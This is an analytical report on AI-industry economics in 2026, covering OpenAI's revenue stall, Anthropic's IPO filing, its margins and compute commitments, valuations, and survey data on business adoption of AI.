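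The Wall Street Journal also cites slower growth at ChatGPT. According to Infobae, OpenAI had missed internal targets for both revenue and users by late April. Flat fees made the slowdown more costly because OpenAI's consumer revenue grows mainly when more people subscribe. Anthropic's revenue grows whenever existing customers use more tokens, which is probably why its quarterly revenue could rise eightfold in nine months. A subscription business with tens of millions of customers is unlikely to grow that fast.

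OpenAI has since recovered some of the lost ground. Brockman credited a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ChatGPT Work, the company's product for office tasks. Gulf News also cited aggressive price cuts. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, looked at about 120,000 companies using Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. At the start of the year Anthropic received three quarters of what they spent on the two, but by September the split was roughly even.

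Spending across the whole market can't have been split that evenly. If businesses accounted for slightly more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, they paid it between $5 billion and $6 billion, while Anthropic's usage fees alone came to around $13 billion. OpenRouter's sample probably misses much of the spending by very large customers, including what they buy through cloud marketplaces. The sample's shift toward OpenAI is more credible than the even split, since OpenAI's total revenue did grow slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter. Anthropic's lead in total revenue still widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

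Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed Anthropic's slower third quarter on a run of Claude Opus models that users disliked, customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Understanding AI raised the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearly saturated. If Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October is right, the run rate had grown about 23% since the end of July, which is a further slowdown but still too fast to suggest saturation.

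### OpenAI's missed fourth-quarter target

OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion in October and November, well short of both its internal outlook for the quarter and the $70 billion it had told investors to expect by the end of the year. The two targets may well come from the same plan. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months at a constant monthly rate would have brought the run rate to about $62.6 billion by the end of November, so the actual figure was 20% below that pace.

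The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed much of the reported stagnation in OpenAI's revenue growth on GPT-6.2, which got a more mixed response than GPT-6, as Hindustan Times reported. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quoted an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

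According to Gupta, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, when more than three quarters of the two months had already passed. A disappointing model can therefore explain why there was no late jump in November, but not why October was weak.

OpenAI also mistakenly undercounted most subscribers' use of the new models at launch, so they took longer to reach their limits and had less reason to buy extra credits. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on Sol. OpenAI hasn't said whether the error noticeably affected its revenue. Any effect would have lasted two weeks at most and been limited to what subscribers spent beyond the flat fee.

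Price cuts are another possible cause of the stall. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* noted that both companies have lowered some prices. In October OpenAI also introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which cost half as much as two other models in its range. When a price falls by 20%, as Astra's did, customers have to use 25% more tokens to keep revenue level. In the third quarter usage evidently grew by much more than that, because revenue rose by half while prices were falling. Lower prices could therefore have caused the stall only if usage growth had also slowed, and OpenAI hasn't published usage figures that would show whether it did.

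Forlini also points to new competitors. Google's Neon model came out in late November and has gained share in OpenRouter's data. Amazon released its Ergo model in the first days of December, too late to have affected the November figure. Anthropic is the more likely cause of the stall, since OpenAI was trying to win the same business customers and Anthropic's estimated run rate was still rising in October. That rise also suggests the stall reflected a problem at OpenAI more than a sudden loss of interest in AI.

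A burst of activity after the GPT-6 launch fits the dates better than most of these explanations. It would have inflated the run rate for September. If some customers were only trying the new model, their usage would have faded in October while ordinary sales kept growing, and the total would have looked flat. No public information confirms this, but a company that set its target from a launch-month peak would probably miss it.

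OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters but replied to other outlets, telling Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The doubling happened before the stall began. The advertising claim is relevant to October and November but doesn't help OpenAI's case much. Advertising probably added about $1 billion to the run rate between August and early November. If part of that came after September and the total still stood at $50 billion, sales of everything else were flat or slightly down.

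## Computing costs, long-term contracts and the growth that valuations assume

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue was roughly $10 billion, and The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, meaning the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue after the company left out some of those costs. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) gives a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably the same loss before the adjustments. Anthropic spent about 85 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter on its own adjusted measure.

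The comparison is rough because each lab decides what to leave out, but different definitions can't explain a gap that wide. Part of it is probably the computing OpenAI uses to serve the nine in ten ChatGPT users who pay nothing. Anthropic's prospectus lets outsiders examine its costs much more closely.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.29 billion. The table shows these costs in cents per dollar of revenue. The row for staff and everything else is the total minus the other rows.

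| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Cost | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to serve paying customers | $2.38 billion | 15 cents |
| Computing for free use of Claude | at most $0.64 billion | 4 cents |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 36 cents |
| Partner fees and marketing | about $3.2 billion | 19 cents |
| Staff and everything else | about $4.9 billion | 30 cents |
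| Total | $16.98 billion | $1.04 |

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. Outsiders can't check the 85%, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the computing bill between customers and research. If a tenth of the whole bill were counted as a cost of serving customers instead of research, the gross margin would fall to about 80%, but the company's overall profit or loss wouldn't change.

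The partner fees, mostly the cloud marketplaces' cut, are harder to explain. If the marketplaces received all of the reported $2.7 billion rise in these fees, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales, compared with 16 cents in 2025. Either their cut has more than doubled or the $2.7 billion includes other payments.

Anthropic's total spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Spending nearly quadrupled, but revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic says it reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs didn't move with demand, and when customers arrived faster than expected it earned more from the same chips. The company also said that demand exceeded its available computing capacity throughout the period. Such a shortage lowers the ratio, because hardly any chips sit idle and the company has little reason to offer discounts.

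In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs rose about 77% from the second quarter to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose 47%. This raised computing costs to 58% of revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the increase mainly on $5 billion of capacity bought at short notice. Such capacity costs more per unit than capacity under long contracts.

### An $80.7 billion loss with little cash behind it

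Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from a change in the accounting value of convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Amazon, Google and others had invested billions of dollars through these notes, Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

Suppose an investor lends a startup $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. When the startup is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion. The note counts as debt until it converts, and Anthropic records such notes at their current value. A startup that does the same reports a loss of $8 billion because its debt has grown by that amount, even though it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the debt is removed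 from the accounts.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026), and at $965 billion in May, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The notes became worth far more, and revaluing them and some related instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the half-year's loss. Only $0.7 billion of the remaining $8.4 billion was an operating loss, so most of the rest probably came from financing as well. The revaluation reflects a real loss for other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when the notes convert, but it has no bearing on whether selling Claude makes money.

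The operating result is a better guide to that, but Anthropic reports it in two ways. Under standard accounting rules, the company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. Its adjusted figure was a profit of $1.62 billion. Share-based pay accounts for $2.2 billion of the $2.3 billion difference. It uses no cash, which is the argument for leaving it out. But employees would want more salary if they got no shares, and every new share reduces existing holders' stake in the company, so the standard figure seems closer to the truth here.

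The third quarter is less clear because Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules but an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Roughly $2 billion of the difference was a non-cash charge for matching donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had a standard operating profit of about $1.4 billion, though outsiders can't tell how often similar charges will come up.

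Anthropic's cash figures look better. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings because its suppliers own most of the machines. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Forlini, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year. An unnamed source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion, which would last a little under three years at that rate.

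### Why cheaper tokens need not raise margins

Better chips and software make each token cheaper to produce, but the labs pass much of the saving on to customers. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40%, partly through a lower price, while "preserving our margins." If a lab sells a million tokens for $10 and produces them for $1.50, it earns $8.50, a margin of 85%. If both the price and the production cost fall by 40%, the margin is still 85%, but the lab earns only $5.10 per million tokens and has to sell two thirds more to earn the same total. If a competitor forces the price down to $6 before the lab's costs fall, the margin drops to 75%.

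The labs have been selling more tokens because agents use more of them per task, as Rolfes argued in the Morningstar interview. When customers pay by the token, the extra use brings in revenue, though the labs must find enough chips at a decent price. On a flat subscription, the extra use only adds to costs. Take a $20 subscriber who uses $4 of computing a month. If computing costs halve and the subscriber starts using an agent that needs six times as many tokens, the monthly cost rises to $12 and the margin falls from 80% to 40%. Usage caps limit this cost, but tightening them risks annoying customers.

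Models also go out of date quickly. According to OnlyCFO, models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company books training under research and development, which the gross margin leaves out. Software companies do the same, but they can usually sell a program for years after writing it. OnlyCFO recalculated Anthropic's first-half margin with half of research and development included, a share chosen only for illustration, and got 55.5%. Including all of it, about $9.7 billion, gives roughly 26%. (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes the $9.7 billion as computing costs alone, but that can't be right, because the whole computing bill was $8.95 billion.)

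The true margin lies somewhere between 26% and 85%. A lab that stopped training would earn the higher margin for a few months, then lose customers to rivals with newer models. Much of its training spending therefore goes toward keeping existing revenue, and some goes toward growth. OnlyCFO adds that building new models could become cheaper if AI does more of the research. For now, a late release is expensive because sales of the old model fall while the lab keeps paying for the new one.

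PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, estimated in June that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%, to be worth the $965 billion of its May funding round. PitchBook put Anthropic's margin at about 44%, compared with 85% in the prospectus, apparently because it counted all computing as a cost of sales. Calculated that way, the margin was 45% in the first half and 42% in the third quarter. PitchBook calculated that a margin below 35% would reduce Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. Another seven cents of computing costs per dollar of revenue would lower the third-quarter margin to 35%, and those costs rose by ten cents in the third quarter alone.

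### Compute commitments

The labs have agreed to buy far more computing than they use today. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to Mint. Lower figures still circulate because the first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. They mixed minimums, maximums and estimates, and got totals from $630 billion to $807 billion. The amended filing of November 2 gave $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic also has agreements that fix no dollar amount, worth a further $150 billion to $175 billion.

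About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. The German financial site finanzen.net, in *Anthropic-IPO*, puts that half at $452 billion, with $71 billion due in the first twelve months. Spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, the $452 billion is $106 billion a year, about 1.3 times Anthropic's estimated run rate of $80 billion at the end of October.

OpenAI has reportedly committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Over five years that is $150 billion a year, three times its run rate of $50 billion. The average could be closer to $190 billion, since only four years remain until the end of 2030. Payments will start lower and rise as suppliers deliver the capacity, but OpenAI couldn't pay anything like the average now. Even if all its revenue went to suppliers, its $130 billion of cash would cover the rest of a $150 billion annual bill for only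 about 16 months. It has to multiply its revenue, persuade investors to pay, or buy less. Kitson describes the commitments as non-binding, which makes buying less easier than the headline number suggests.

Anthropic has less room to back out of its contracts. These are the largest ones in its prospectus, with the exit terms that Tom's Hardware collected. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out AI computing.

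| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five-year leases | no, except on default |
| SpaceX's AI division | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
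| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in limited cases; pays only for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
| AMD | over $20 billion expected | from 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract; no fixed dollar amount |

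Anthropic's main way to reduce its computing commitments is to end its SpaceX contract, which it can do with three months' notice. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their machines. Tully estimates that 70% of the $630 billion in seven of the main contracts cannot be cancelled.

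Anthropic could also try to rent out capacity it doesn't need. SpaceX's AI division already rents computers to Anthropic, even though it makes its own model. But resale depends on the terms of each contract and on finding a buyer. It would help if Anthropic lost customers to a competitor, though much less if demand for AI fell generally, because its rivals would probably have idle chips too.

Kahn worries most that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. At the end of September, Anthropic owed its suppliers about 65 times the $13.8 billion that its customers had contracted to spend. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. It also told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

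If growth stopped, Anthropic's revenue would stay at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year. Paying suppliers the average of $106 billion a year, plus roughly $24 billion for partner fees, marketing, salaries and other cash costs, would leave an annual shortfall of about $62 billion. Anthropic has close to $240 billion, including the money from its share sale, which would cover that shortfall for nearly four years. It is therefore in no immediate danger of running out of money, and it could cancel the SpaceX contract well before it did. But its bills for the next twelve months alone average about $195 million a day, which gives it a strong reason to keep selling.

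### Valuations and the growth behind them

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion.

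Anthropic's valuation is nearly 19 times its revenue run rate, using the fully diluted value and the October estimate, while OpenAI's is 25 times. Buyers of OpenAI's shares would therefore pay more for each dollar of sales, even though OpenAI has stopped growing for now and loses more money than Anthropic. That may be why OpenAI has already had to lower both the amount it wants to raise and the valuation. Neither multiple is extreme compared with those of stock market favourites. A Reuters story carried by Euronext put the software company Palantir at 53 times its expected revenue for the year, and SpaceX at 41.6.

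Valuing a company at a multiple of its sales only makes sense if profits follow. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like other large companies at a valuation of $2 trillion, or $44 billion to $60 billion at $1.5 trillion. With a healthy operating margin of 27.5%, Anthropic would keep about 21 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax, so even the $1.5 trillion valuation would require revenue of roughly $215 billion to $290 billion a year. That is four to five times the $54.7 billion expected for 2026 in finanzen.at's *What History Says Happens to Big IPOs in Their First Year* (2026).

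According to the Reuters story, the valuation rests on the bankers' forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, which would require growth of almost 90% a year for two years. Anthropic's estimated growth of 23% between July and October would come to nearly 130% a year if it continued, so growth could slow a good deal further and still meet the forecast. Analysts expect no profit under standard accounting rules until 2029, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Roberts in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*.

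Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, values Anthropic at $1.475 trillion in his central case, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. He assumes revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%. Revenue would have to grow by about a third every year for a decade, to nearly 1% of today's world output. To get the margin, he assumes that Anthropic earns three quarters of its revenue from premium models, at a margin close to 40%, and the rest from a mass market, at about 10%, and then deducts the cost of regulation.

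In Damodaran's worst case for Anthropic, revenue reaches only $200 billion by 2036, margins sink to mass-market levels and computing stays scarce. The company is then worth minus $373 billion and does not survive. In the best case it is worth $4.04 trillion. The worst-case revenue is still almost four times this year's expected revenue, so Anthropic could grow enormously and fail because it has bought computing for a much bigger company.

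Damodaran later raised the estimated costs of computing and regulation and cut the valuation of Anthropic to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. That calculation treats the computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The result was close to the offer price, and Damodaran said, "It terrifies me that I'm so close to a banker's price."

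Anthropic's share price has also been volatile. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They fell below the $83 offer price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*) and touched $73.85 the next day. The German stock site aktiencheck.de, in *Anthropic Aktie*, attributed the drop more to a general sell-off in technology shares than to news about Anthropic. By December 4 the shares had risen to about $120, 45% above the offer price, which values the company at nearly $2.2 trillion fully diluted, or 27 times the October run rate.

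That price comes from trading in a small fraction of Anthropic's shares. The company sold roughly 6% of itself, by Roberts' estimate, and most earlier investors can't sell yet. Up to 303 million more shares become tradable on December 15, and about 1.3 billion in all by early February, more than the company sold in November.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Seven chip makers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft had already agreed to invest $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. According to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, the May 2026 funding round included $15 billion from large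 cloud companies, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part.

Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends the money on computing from a cloud company, which uses it to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, which its investors take as a sign of strong demand for AI. They bid up its shares, making its next investment easier. But the chip maker supplied the money itself, and the sales didn't require any demand from the office workers or programmers who would use the lab's product. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a source of sales.

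The usual reply is that suppliers' money buys real shares and that most of the investment comes from elsewhere. Anthropic's figures support this. Its suppliers paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, and outside investors put in about three times as much. The suppliers' $26 billion is less than 3% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend, though it is more than a third of its bills for the next twelve months. Most importantly, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while computing cost $18.8 billion and operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. The suppliers' money therefore isn't paying for the computing Anthropic uses now, but it may well help pay for the much larger amounts to come. The reply will then hold only if customers' spending keeps up.

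This defence is weaker for OpenAI. Its payments to Microsoft in 2025 were close to half of its costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and exceeded its revenue. Investors therefore had to cover the bill, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google may also be somewhat less dangerous to it than they look, because both suppliers own part of the company. At the offer price, each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, about as much as the minimum Anthropic must pay each of them under its contract over seven to ten years. If Anthropic couldn't pay, both would have good reason to renegotiate before they ruined their own investment. The shares also give these two companies, which are among Anthropic's biggest suppliers, a stake in how fast it grows.

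## How many businesses use AI and how much they spend

A quarter of American businesses with employees used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to the Census Bureau results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that May and June said their organisation used AI regularly. The results differ because the two surveyors asked different people and counted different things as use. Estimates from other sources fall nearly everywhere in between.

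### Who answers and what counts as use

The Census Bureau designed its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to represent all employers. The survey counts each firm once, regardless of size, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. By contrast, 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, who came from 97 countries, worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). McKinsey counted an organisation as using AI if it did so regularly in at least one business function.

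Some surveyors weight their results by employment, which can greatly change the adoption rate. Suppose nine shops with ten employees each don't use AI and one company with 910 employees does. The adoption rate is 10% counted by firm and 91% weighted by employment, even if most of the company's staff never use AI. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to executives, gave an employment-weighted rate of 78% in November 2025. The Census Bureau's rate, counted by firm, was about 18% that winter.

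Differences in samples and weighting can't explain most of this gap, although Allen thinks they are the main reason for it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers from the same winter by employment and got 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

The rest probably comes from how the question is worded and who answers it. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and until October 2026 its examples of AI were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. A manager who drafts letters in ChatGPT might not recognise their own use in those examples. Executives may know more about what goes on across a large company, though Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives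 in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. In Britain the figure was 71%, about twice the 35% that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found among businesses with ten or more employees.

Surveys of small businesses show a similar gap. The Census Bureau's AI use rates for firms with fewer than 50 employees were between 21% and 24% in early October, averaged over six surveys. The US Chamber of Commerce puts the share of small businesses using AI at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs found a rate of 86% among 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who apply for such a programme are presumably more interested in new tools than the average owner.

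The highest numbers come from surveys with very narrow samples. PYMNTS's *Enterprise AI Gains Ground, but Scale Remains Uneven* (2026) reports that 95% of financial firms broadly use new AI in data and technology, based on a survey of 60 technology executives in three industries. If the executives were spread evenly across the industries, the 95% represents 19 of 20 people.

The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of all American businesses that use AI, although it is probably too low for large companies. About 10% of the businesses that received the survey last winter answered it, so the figure's accuracy also depends on the other 90% using AI at a similar rate.

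Changes in survey wording make the trend in AI use harder to follow. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and just under 10% of firms said yes. In November it began asking about any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. The share of manufacturers saying yes rose by 159% at the switch, presumably because a factory that used AI only for marketing could now say yes.

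In October 2026 an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", followed by a note giving the old name, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "Do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the next survey. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The "no" answers fell by almost as much and the "yes" answers barely moved, so the adoption rate is probably still comparable with earlier surveys.

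### Payment records and the official surveys

Payment records don't depend on how people interpret survey questions. Ramp, an American company that handles businesses' corporate card and invoice payments, publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that pay for AI. That share reached 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Of Ramp's customers, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, so at least half of the businesses that pay for AI must pay both companies.

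The index misses free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's more than 85,000 customers also aren't a random sample of businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless described the September index as the share of "all businesses" that paid for AI. If that were right, more than half of the businesses paying for AI would not have reported using it to the Census Bureau.

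In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The list of industries covered by Eurostat's 2024 survey, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, leaves out banks and insurers, which are likely heavy users of AI.

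| Source | Latest figure | Who counts | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | 25%, two weeks to November 1, 2026 | all US employers except farms, each firm equally | AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Eurostat enterprise survey | 20%, 2025 | EU businesses with 10 or more staff, in selected industries | at least one AI technology from a list |
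| UK Business Insights and Conditions Survey | 35%, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | at least one AI technology |
| Ramp AI Index | 56.8%, October 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp | a payment for an AI product that month; no question asked |
| Atlanta Fed, Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78%, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | an executive reports that the firm uses AI |
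| McKinsey survey | nearly 90%, May and June 2026 | respondents in 97 countries, many at large companies | regular use in at least one business function |

All the sources with several years of data show adoption rising. The share of British businesses using AI has nearly tripled since late 2023. American businesses have also predicted their own use accurately. Their answers to the Census survey last winter implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and 21.8% were by late July.

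### Seats, trials and daily use

A business can count as an AI user by all of these measures and still hardly use AI. Sellers often announce how many seats they have sold, but a seat count, like the Ramp index, measures purchases rather than use. If a company buys 1,000 standard ChatGPT Business seats at $20 a month each and only 200 employees use theirs, it pays $100 a month per user. OpenAI still receives $20,000 a month until the contract comes up for renewal, when the company has an obvious reason to cancel the 800 unused seats.

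Far more businesses and workers have tried AI than use it often. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that 88% of the small businesses it covered had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently. A national survey that Allen cites found that 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

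ONS has begun asking British businesses how extensively they use AI. Among businesses with ten or more employees that use AI, 10% reported extensive use, or about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The average business using AI had 1.6 kinds of AI technology in June 2026, up from 1.4 in late 2023, so British adoption has spread mostly through new light users. Large businesses were often unsure how much their staff used AI, so the figure for extensive use may change as ONS repeats the question. American businesses that use AI also tend to use it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions.

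In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of the small-business owners who used AI had a standalone chatbot and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Most of them used AI daily, but 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. In Britain, 44.5% of businesses using AI had adopted it through free software and 42.8% through purchased software, according to AGR's *Manufacturing and retail are falling behind on AI* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the ONS data. A lab can therefore gain many business users without much revenue.

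### A small group of heavy spenders

The typical Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the price of a standard ChatGPT Business seat. Firms in the top 10% spent $801. Those in the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee, or $122,000 over a year. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so a fall in startup funding could hurt many of them at once.

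Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. About 11,900 customers supplied 74% of it in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million each, according to The Indian Express. The other 10,000 spent less than $1 million each, so together they accounted for less than $10 billion of the roughly $26 billion from all 11,900. The top 1,900 must therefore have brought in at least $16 billion, about 45% of Anthropic's revenue that year.

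Kharazian worries that heavy spending isn't spreading beyond these sectors. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, and spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The average price per token fell 21% over the month, so token usage must have risen by more than a quarter to keep spending level. This helps explain OpenAI's stalled run rate, because it suggests that falling prices offset strong growth in usage. But the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so price cuts may account for only part of the decline.

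The Anthropic figure is harder to reconcile with outside estimates that the company's run rate kept climbing that month. The estimates may be too high, or the growth may have come from very large customers who buy through cloud marketplaces and don't appear in Ramp's data.

### Industries and tasks

Industries that mostly handle information use AI the most. In early May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the American information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, but about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Britain the rate ranged from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction. Rates can also differ widely within an industry. Kent Applied found that American nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

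Averaged over six Census surveys to early October, 40.7% of American businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine employees and 23.3% of the smallest businesses, according to Willison. The smallest businesses may use AI more than those with five to nine employees partly because the owner of a three-person firm doesn't need an IT department's permission.

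Businesses most often use AI for sales, marketing and writing, but they spend the most on it in engineering. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of American businesses using AI had it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information, at 50%. Engineering teams, whose coding agents use far more tokens, accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

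Customer support is the first other area to show signs of heavy spending. Its share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects that companies are deploying customer service chatbots, but doubts that this work will earn the labs as much as coding, because cheaper models can often do it. At the prices in the earlier shop example, moving a support conversation from Astra to Luna would cut the revenue from it by almost 99%.

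### Tools the employer did not buy

Some employees use AI that their employer hasn't bought or approved, often called shadow AI. ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. The gap between these figures overstates shadow use because the figure for workers includes self-employed people and use for study, and because large businesses, which employ many people, are more likely to use AI.

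The American survey supplement that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses is a better test because the same businesses answered both questions. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. So at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without the firm reporting any use. Weighted by employment, the two figures are 41% and 32%, so at least 9% of employees work at such firms. The true shares are probably higher, because some other firms had adopted AI but their workers weren't using it in their tasks.

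The survey covers only the use that these firms knew about, so it misses whatever employees hide. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, given how many executives now report adoption. That seems right for the surveys, but staff at a firm that reports adoption may still be using a different tool from the one the company pays for.

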